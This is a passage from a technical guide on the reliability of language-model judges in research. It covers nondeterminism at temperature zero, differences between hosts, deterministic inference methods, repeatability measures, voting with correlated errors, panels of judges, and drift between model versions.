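Setting the temperature to zero reduced the changes in verdicts but did not end them. Across 690 calls, Tamba tried two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. The strictest configuration forced greedy decoding by setting top-k to 1, which lets the software consider only the most probable token. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, and random sampling can't be the cause.

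Those seven items were borderline cases, so the 14% to 29% instability rate doesn't apply to safety verdicts in general. On a test with hundreds of clear-cut items, a few changed verdicts would hardly affect the overall pass rate. They matter more when a decision depends on a particular item, or when a model's score is close to a threshold. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how often the grader gives different verdicts on the same item, alongside the scores.

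Other studies also leave the temperature unset. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Its main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, ran at temperature zero. Its second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was used to confirm the findings and ran at the default temperature of 1.0 because the researchers had not set one. Some of the disagreement between the two judges may therefore come from random variation in the second judge's verdicts. The study lists the second judge's temperature in its table of settings.

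*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that a judge's scores varied more at higher temperatures. The judge rated 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The correlation between a response's average score and its intended level stayed at about 0.88 throughout. However, the responses came from three widely spaced levels (−3, 0 and +3), and the correlation used averages of five scores. Scores at temperature 1 would distinguish items less reliably in a study with one score per item and smaller differences between items.

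### One model name, many hosts

Researchers who want reproducible labels are often told to use an open-weight model at temperature zero. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) tested this advice on OpenRouter, a service with a single API that passes each request to one of many hosting companies. The researchers used eight models, on 33 hosts in total, to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, and repeated this 100 times for every sentence with each model. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about a million labels in all.

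Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences kept the same label in all 100 runs through OpenRouter. On the team's own hardware at temperature zero, every sentence kept the same label in all 100 runs.

A sentence fails this test if its label changes in just one of 100 runs, so the 26% does not mean that three quarters of the labels were arbitrary. If every label had a 1% chance of deviating, only 37% of sentences would keep the same label in all 100 runs. The changes probably cluster on ambiguous sentences, some of which may switch often. For a study that labels each sentence once, the share of labels that would differ in a second run is a more useful figure.

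Switching between hosts explains only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of it arose within individual hosts, so always using the same host would have left most of it in place. This fits the batching explanation, since a commercial host serves many customers at once. Running the model on their own hardware helps researchers because they control all the traffic, but changing the number of simultaneous requests or the GPU can still change the scores.

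A model's results can also differ persistently between hosts. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 32 times on a mathematics test with each of several hosts, and the scores differed by host although the model was nominally the same (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, is one possible reason for such differences. Storing 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 at 4 bits. The quantised model is cheaper to run, but its parameters are slightly different, which changes its scores on every item. A team that stays with one quantised copy gets the same change each time, but verdicts can vary from run to run if a routing service sends some requests to a quantised copy and others to the full model.

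Setting a seed does not fix any of this. A seed makes random draws repeatable, but greedy decoding involves no draws, and the seed does not affect batching or hardware. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) includes a table of where variation enters AI systems, which notes that a seed usually can't remove differences that arise in a provider's serving system. The table also lists causes on the researcher's side, such as a prompt assembled differently or a parser that retries after a timeout. For instance, a judge pipeline that inserts the current date into its template sends a different prompt every day. Before blaming the provider for a changed verdict, researchers should compare the exact text their code sent in both runs.

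### Models without a temperature setting

Even for models that accept a temperature of zero, Google does not promise identical answers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at that setting as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 are not the only models that researchers can't set to zero, and what happens when they try depends on the model and the route:

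| Model and route | What happens to a request with temperature = 0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, through Anthropic | It fails with an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | It runs, but the setting has no effect |
| GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI | It fails with an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, through Google | It runs, but the setting has no effect |

Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that setting the temperature for Claude to any value other than the default causes an error. OpenRouter drops the setting instead, so the same script can fail when it calls Anthropic directly but run through OpenRouter. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many providers, OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a similar restriction. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a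 user who tried a temperature of 0.1 posted an error message saying that the models supported only the default value of 1.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that custom temperatures have no effect on that model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* tells developers to control determinism with the model's thinking level and a fixed reply format. A fixed format prevents unreadable replies, but the judge can still write "include" in one run and "exclude" in the next.

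An error is better for research than a silently ignored temperature setting, which can lead a team to report "temperature 0" in its methods section when the judge ran at the provider's default.

The same models also tend to reason before they answer. Claude Opus 5 does so unless the user turns it off, whereas Opus 4.8 did not reason by default. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has reasoning effort levels from "low" to "max" and no setting that turns reasoning off. Claude Opus 5 omits the text of its reasoning by default, so researchers can't look for where two runs diverged. They can request a summary of the reasoning, or turn reasoning off at all but the two highest effort levels.

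To screen 1,000 abstracts, the team may therefore have to choose between a stronger judge that it can't set to greedy decoding and an older or open-weight one that it can. The stronger judge could still be the better choice if it misses fewer relevant papers. The team would then have to measure how much its verdicts vary between runs, and perhaps average them over several runs.

### Fixes and what they cost

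The simplest way to remove batch effects is to process one item at a time on a machine that nobody else is using. This wastes most of a GPU's capacity, so commercial services don't do it, but it may be acceptable for 1,000 abstracts and a small model.

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch, so a server can keep batching requests without the batch size affecting the answers. When Thinking Machines Lab switched them on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without these kernels, 55 seconds with them, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

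*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang based on these kernels. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Most runs took 25% to 45% longer in deterministic mode. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. At release, it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it did not support every setup with more than two GPUs.

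A slowdown of a third is minor for a research team, since a 20-second screening run would take about 27 seconds. The greater difficulty is that the team must control the server or use a host that offers such a mode.

Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors without making the order of operations constant. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bfloat16. They therefore built LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between conditions.

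Batch-invariant kernels give identical outputs on the same hardware and software, but Thinking Machines Lab warns that another GPU or software version may give a different result. FP32 doesn't guarantee identical outputs, but it kept nearly all of them the same across two types of GPU. Batch-invariant kernels therefore suit a team that wants to rerun its own judge on the same setup, while FP32 is more useful to a team that expects others to repeat its study on different machines.

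LLM-42, the system from Gond and colleagues, tries to avoid slowing down requests that don't need determinism. It works in a cycle:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way, with whatever batch size is fastest.
2. It recalculates those tokens together in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order.
3. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens to the user and continues.
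4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recalculated token at that position, discards the rest and resumes from there.

Errors are rare enough for this to be efficient. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the speed for everyone from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 cut it only to 911. LLM-42's advantage is smaller for a research group whose requests all need determinism, but it would let a commercial host offer repeatable judging more cheaply to the few customers who want it.

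### The same wrong verdict every time

On a deterministic server, the judge in the running example could miss the same 30 relevant papers in every run. Removing the variation may still help researchers find the cause of an error, because they can change one line of the prompt and know that any new verdict comes from that change.

A deterministic verdict on a near-tie is also partly arbitrary. Suppose one order of addition puts "exclude" ahead by a single rounding step, and another, equally valid order puts "include" ahead. A server that always uses the first order will return "exclude" in 100 runs out of 100. Someone who saw only those verdicts would think the judge clearly favored exclusion, even though a kernel that used the second order would have produced "include" every time.

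## Does running the judge again, or using several judges, help?

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of the random variation between runs, but not errors that the judge makes consistently. Adding other models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because language models often make the same mistakes on the same items.

### Measuring repeatability

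The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict on an item. If a judge includes an abstract in 43 of 50 runs, the flip rate is 14%. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, because either run can be the one that differs from the most common verdict. Researchers who report "flips" should therefore say which figure they mean.

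Researchers can also treat the runs as separate raters and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, as Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) do in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. Alpha allows for how often the judge uses each label. If two runs of the screening judge each include 120 of the 1,000 abstracts and differ on 20, alpha is 0.91. If each run included only 10 abstracts and they still differed on 20, they would have no inclusions in common, and alpha would be about zero even though they agreed on 98% of abstracts.

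Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, brought a third measure to LLM judges. McDonald's omega comes from psychology, where it shows how consistently the questions in a test measure the same thing. Here each run takes the place of a question. If errors in different runs are unrelated,

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

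where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly run $i$ reflects the judge's underlying verdict and $\theta_i$ is the variance of its random error. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small open-weight models pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega was between 0.42 and 0.80. At temperature zero it was 1 for all three models, which they don't accept as evidence of quality.

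Omega is easy to misread because it describes the combined result of all the runs. If half of the variance in a single run is random error, omega for 100 runs is 0.99. Omega also comes from a model of numerical scores, while these judges chose among the letters A to E. For a study that uses one run per item, the flip rate or alpha is more informative.

### How many runs are enough?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. Both answers in each pair were good, which made the choice hard. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, and for each judge it was above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in every run, so these flips combine random variation with any effect of position.

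Yagubyan then drew smaller samples of runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

If every question had the average flip rate, three runs would have been enough for 95%:

$$0.864^3 + 3 \times 0.864^2 \times 0.136 = 0.95$$

More runs were needed because the flips were concentrated on certain questions. Three runs reached 95% on the 14 most stable questions, but even 50 runs did not reach it on the other 15 questions, where the flip rate averaged 23.6%. The paper's abstract implies that 15 runs give 95% on these less stable questions, but the detailed results show only 90%.

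When two answers are nearly tied, the majority of 50 runs is an unreliable reference. If a judge prefers answer A in 52% of runs, the majority of another 50 runs would favour B about a third of the time. It makes more sense to call such a comparison a tie than to keep running it.

Eleven runs is therefore not a general rule. The figure comes from two small, older models judging deliberately difficult pairs. At temperature zero, their average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though the verdicts on one question still split evenly. A team can find its own number by running the judge ten times on about a hundred items. For the 1,000 abstracts, 11 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $44. The team could also run the judge three times and have a person read every abstract on which the runs differ. Those disagreements help identify doubtful cases, which a majority vote hides.

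Averaging also reduces noise in scores. In Yagubyan's data, 45% of the variance in scores on a ten-point scale was random, and a single score was uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs would reduce it to 0.4 points. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so even nine runs would rarely separate them.

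### Consistent but biased

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge screening papers for a review includes a certain relevant paper in 20% of runs. A majority vote over 11 runs would include it only about 1% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found an extreme case of a judge that was consistent but biased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest among the judges whose reliability they measured. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was only 0.2 points. Running Qwen 3 8B again would have reproduced its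 preference for one position almost perfectly.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, also found that judges can repeat their own scores consistently but agree poorly with people. Two small open-weight judges each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34, and their scores were on average 23 and 10 points too high. The human raters' scores correlated at 0.97 with each other, which is unusually high for open-ended answers, so disagreement between people can't explain much of the gap.

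### Swapping answers and rewording prompts

Researchers can detect some biases without human labels by making a change that should not affect the verdict. If they swap the order of two answers, the same answer should still win. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the typical judge changed its preferred answer after a swap in 9% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their preferred answer less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

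A study should report both the share of verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped and the judge's overall preference for one position. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks whichever answer comes first on ten pairs and whichever comes second on ten others. It has no overall preference for either position, but a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order. The usual remedy is to count those pairs as ties, which does not correct other biases, such as a model's preference for its own answers.

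The screening judge reads one abstract at a time, so the team has no answers to swap, but it can reword the instructions. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this.

Barrie and colleagues built software that automates the test. It keeps the instructions on reply format fixed and uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite the rest of the prompt in versions increasingly different from the original. The judge labels the same texts with each version, and the software calculates Krippendorff's alpha across the results. Barrie and colleagues call this the prompt stability score and suggest that researchers investigate any value below 0.8.

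One study measured the stability of GPT-3.5's labels on 12 tasks, both when the same prompt was rerun and when it was reworded. Repeated runs of the original prompt mostly gave an alpha above 0.8, but on several tasks stability fell quickly after even slight rewording. One of the least stable tasks was guessing how Americans had voted from profiles that left out their party and ideology. A newer OpenAI model was no more stable on that task, probably because the profiles contained too little information. The full experiment used about three million labels and cost $158, but a 2% sample costing about $3 showed the same trends on most tasks.

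A low stability score needs checking because the paraphrasing program can change a prompt's meaning. If it drops one of the review's inclusion criteria, the verdicts should change. Barrie and colleagues link stability to validity, though they acknowledge that a stable model may be consistently wrong. A high score is weaker evidence of validity than they suggest, because ten wordings of the same criteria can all lead the judge to the same misunderstanding.

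*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the US research organisation RAND that changes the graded material but not the judge's prompt. The tool can add blank lines to an answer, paraphrase it, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content, none of which should alter the verdict. It can also rewrite an answer so that the correct label reverses, to check that the verdict changes too, and it submits identical copies to test repeatability.

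Dev and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found none that was reliable on every benchmark. They also conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, but their evidence for this is weak. On student essays with a six-point scale, the average pass rate was 60% for paraphrased essays and between 35% and 53% for reformatted ones. But the average was only 38% for unchanged copies, so layout can't be the main cause of the low pass rates. On a benchmark about national security risks, paraphrasing disrupted judges more than layout changes did. Most of these tests used only ten items. To isolate the effect of a change, researchers should compare the judge's verdicts before and after it, and check how often the verdicts change when the text stays the same.

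### Why extra votes from one judge add little

The case for voting usually assumes that errors are independent. If each vote is correct 80% of the time, a majority of three is correct when all three votes are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Votes from the same model are rarely independent, because an abstract that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. The beta-binomial formula allows for this by giving each item its own probability $q$ that a vote is correct. Across items, $q$ follows a beta distribution with mean $p$, the judge's overall accuracy. The distribution's parameters are $\alpha = ps$ and $\beta = (1-p)s$, with $s = 1/\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. A majority of three is correct with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, so its average accuracy is

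$$3\,E[q^2] - 2\,E[q^3], \qquad E[q^2] = p\,\frac{\alpha+1}{s+1}, \qquad E[q^3] = E[q^2]\,\frac{\alpha+2}{s+2}$$

With $p$ = 0.8 and $\rho$ = 0.9, the two averages are 0.784 and 0.776, and the majority is correct about 80% of the time, no better than a single vote. If one vote is wrong, a second is also wrong 92% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

| Correlation between errors | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
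|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.9 | 80.1% | 80.1% |

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured these correlations by running each judge several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was correct 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

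The beta-binomial formula's predictions were typically within one percentage point of the actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlations from the same votes, which partly explains the close fit. Even so, a team can use the formula to decide whether extra runs are worth paying for. If a pilot with human labels shows a correlation near 0.9, the team can skip the extra runs.

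### Panels of different models

When Yang and colleagues combined different judges at a low temperature, the panels were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent, even though models from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli expressed their shared errors as an effective number of independent votes, which for $k$ judges with an average error correlation $\bar\rho$ is

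$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2$$

The effective number of independent judges could not exceed 1/0.391, or 2.6, however many similar judges joined the panel. The panel's majority was correct on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Some of the labels counted as errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

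Comparing panels with the best single judge is a little unfair, because a team needs human labels to know which judge is best. The weakest of the nine judges was correct on only 64% of items. A panel can protect a team without labels from relying on a weak judge, even if it rarely beats a well-chosen one.

Better models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench. Each was correct on 91% to 93% of them, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight ones raised the effective number of independent votes to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%, because the weaker models made more mistakes as well as different ones. On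 300 comparisons about safety, the larger panel was more accurate than the original three, at 71.3% against 68.0%, a difference of ten comparisons.

Extra votes can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two significance tests, one that treats ten judges' votes on 100 items as 1,000 separate observations and one that uses a single observation per item. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference. The same problem applies to repeated runs, since a team that screens 1,000 abstracts 11 times still has a sample of 1,000 abstracts.

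### When false alarms outnumber real failures

Panels can help when the voting rule is chosen to reduce the more common kind of error. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 judges to check its products' replies, each for one kind of failure, such as flattery or a mathematical mistake. Real failures are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is bad and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it raises about ten false alarms for every real failure. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that a second model failed to confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures the judges flagged over six months.

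MagicSchool now runs 16 of the judges three to five times on each reply and flags a failure only if every run finds one. It stops as soon as a run finds no failure, so most replies need about one call. On 2,482 test replies, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% (24) to 48.9% (43). The new system also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written or generated as a check.

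Most of this improvement probably came from changes other than the panels. The team also chose a judge model for each kind of failure and rewrote many of the grading instructions. For example, the new instructions told judges to pass doubtful cases, or to assess the reply as a whole rather than fail it for one checklist item. When the team changed only the number of runs, for three of the judges, requiring three matching verdicts cut the flags by about 40%. If the flags had been false alarms that were independent between runs, almost all of them would have disappeared. Five judges needed no panel and still run only once. One of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of the test replies to none. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the new instructions the main cause.

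They also tuned the system on the same test replies they used to report the results, so it may do worse on new ones. Reviewers checked the flags with a partly automatic method before the changes and entirely by hand afterwards, which makes the two precision figures less comparable.

Requiring unanimity also makes a panel miss more failures. If a judge detects a certain failure in 90% of runs, three runs will all detect it 73% of the time, and five runs only 59%. The 570 severe cases were all unambiguous, so we can't tell from them how many borderline failures the panels miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept missed failures in a system that helps staff improve the products, but they advise against requiring unanimity for live moderation.

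A review team would need the opposite rule, because missing a relevant paper is worse for it than reading an irrelevant one. It could send a paper to full reading if any run includes the abstract. With three runs, a relevant paper that the judge includes 20% of the time would have a 49% chance of a full reading, compared with 10% under a majority vote. An irrelevant paper that the judge includes 5% of the time would have a 14% chance. Both rules would miss a relevant paper that the judge excludes every time.

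## What happens to the results when the model version changes?

A new model version can change a study's results even if the data, prompt and code stay the same. In the running example, the judge includes 70 of the 100 relevant abstracts and 50 of the 900 irrelevant ones, or 12% of the collection. Suppose that a newer version has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The number of abstracts it includes is

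$$0.85 \times 100 + (1 - 0.90) \times 900 = 85 + 90 = 175$$

The inclusion rate rises from 12% to 17.5%, although no abstract has changed.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers found | 70 | 85 |
| Irrelevant papers included | 50 | 90 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Most review teams would prefer the new version, which finds 15 more relevant papers but also gives them 40 more irrelevant ones to read. The old version would score higher on both percent agreement and kappa.

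An unnoticed change partway through a study can do more harm than a planned switch. Suppose the team screens its abstracts in order of publication date, and the version changes halfway. If relevant papers are spread evenly over the years, the judge will include about 12% of the older abstracts and 17.5% of the newer ones. A chart of these rates would make it look as if interest in the topic was growing.

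### Four ways a judge can change

Version drift is a change in verdicts on unchanged items because the model or the system serving it has changed. It can follow from any of four events:

| Event | What changes | What the team notices |
|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias at a new model | The model | Nothing, unless someone reads the changelog |
| The provider changes the serving system behind a fixed name | Safety filters, default settings or hardware | Usually nothing |
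| The team upgrades to a newer model | The model, and often the settings it accepts | The team made the decision itself |
| The provider retires a snapshot | Access to the model | An error message, or replies from a different model |

Some aliases are easy to recognize, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which switched to Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to Google's changelog for the Gemini API. But a name with a version number or a date can also become an alias. On 8 October, eight weeks after the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google announced in the changelog that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In May 2025, Google pointed `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` at a newer version. On Google's cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically return an error instead, according to Google's *Model versions*, so the same name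 can fail on one Google service and reach a different model on another.

Changes in how a model is served are harder to trace. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a fault that put stray characters into models' output. Such characters could stop a parser from finding the verdict. Serving changes also matter for safety tests. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers reach.

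A deliberate upgrade often changes more than the model. Newer Claude models reject a temperature of zero, so a team that ran an older Claude model at zero has to change the sampling along with the model, and cannot tell which change altered the verdicts.

### Notice periods and retirement dates

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get only about two weeks. These are some recent cases:

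| Model | Notice | End date | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Fail |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
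| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Providers don't always keep to what they have announced. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 get three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no reason for these in its list of retirements. A user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

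Many models become unavailable before a research project is finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months. If a journal's reviewers ask for an extra analysis 18 months after a team labelled its data, the team may be unable to run the same judge. Norman and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in March and April 2026, and Anthropic retired it on 15 June. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the parameters of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point.

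### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to version drift with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most striking change was in a test of whether a number was prime, where GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

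Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this interpretation in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that the study had found a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

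Chen and colleagues responded by adding composite numbers to their paper in a revision on 1 August 2023, according to a reply in the comments on the newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. The revised accuracy was 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. If primes and composites were equally common, a version that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June version would then have been close to guessing, but the March version would have done better than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

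A change in the judge's default guess can be enough to alter a study's results. Many abstracts leave out a detail that the inclusion criteria require, such as whether a trial was randomised. If an update makes the judge exclude these abstracts instead of including them, the inclusion rate will fall even though the model understands the criteria as well as before.

The study's results on code also apply to judges. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to add markup around the code, and with the markup removed, its success rate was higher than in March. Similarly, a strict parser could fail to read a judge's verdict if a new version starts to put it in bold. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer opinion survey questions. A similar change in a judge could produce more replies without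 a verdict.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, found almost no change on tasks closer to a judge's work. In April 2023 and again in November, they had GPT-4 label texts for 14 tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a speech in Congress discussed immigration. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points and F1 by 0.022.

The two studies are compatible because a model's default guess matters most when it doesn't know the answer, and GPT-4 could usually recognise a speech about immigration but had trouble with primes. Pangakis and Wolken's result is reassuring about average accuracy, but they do not report how many individual labels changed, so new errors could have replaced old ones without much effect on the average.

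### Newer models as judges

The evidence that newer models give better verdicts depends on the task. The table shows results from Norman and colleagues for two lines of OpenAI models, ordered from oldest to newest. Position bias is in percentage points, and 0 means no bias.

| Model | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
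| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench but hardly changed on MT-Bench. A team that marks mathematics answers would therefore get much better agreement from this upgrade. A team that compares travel blog posts would see almost no improvement in agreement, and its judge would have a stronger position bias.

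GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the labels less often than GPT-4.1 mini did on two of the three benchmarks. The drop on JudgeBench could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 350 items, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drop on MT-Bench. These tests restricted built-in reasoning, which may have lowered the newer model's agreement more than the older model's.

Yang and colleagues tested whether newer or larger versions of a model judge better, comparing four releases of MiniMax M2 and four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets of judging tasks. None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases was statistically significant, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain, and only on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar,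 accuracy rose from 46% to 62%.

These tests could easily have missed small improvements. Suppose that on 60 of LLMBar's 419 pairs, one MiniMax release was right and another was wrong. The difference between them would be significant only if the better release was right on at least 39 of those 60, which would make its overall accuracy at least 4.3 percentage points higher. A real gain of two points would probably go undetected.

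Agreement can also stay similar while the judge becomes stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study, compared how five pairs of model versions scored essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. All five version changes shifted the judge's severity by more than chance would explain. The size and direction of the shift varied, even within one model family, so a team can't predict the effect of the next update from the last one. Some of the shift may come from the hosting platform used in the study, because its model names can be redirected.

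### Drift behind a fixed name

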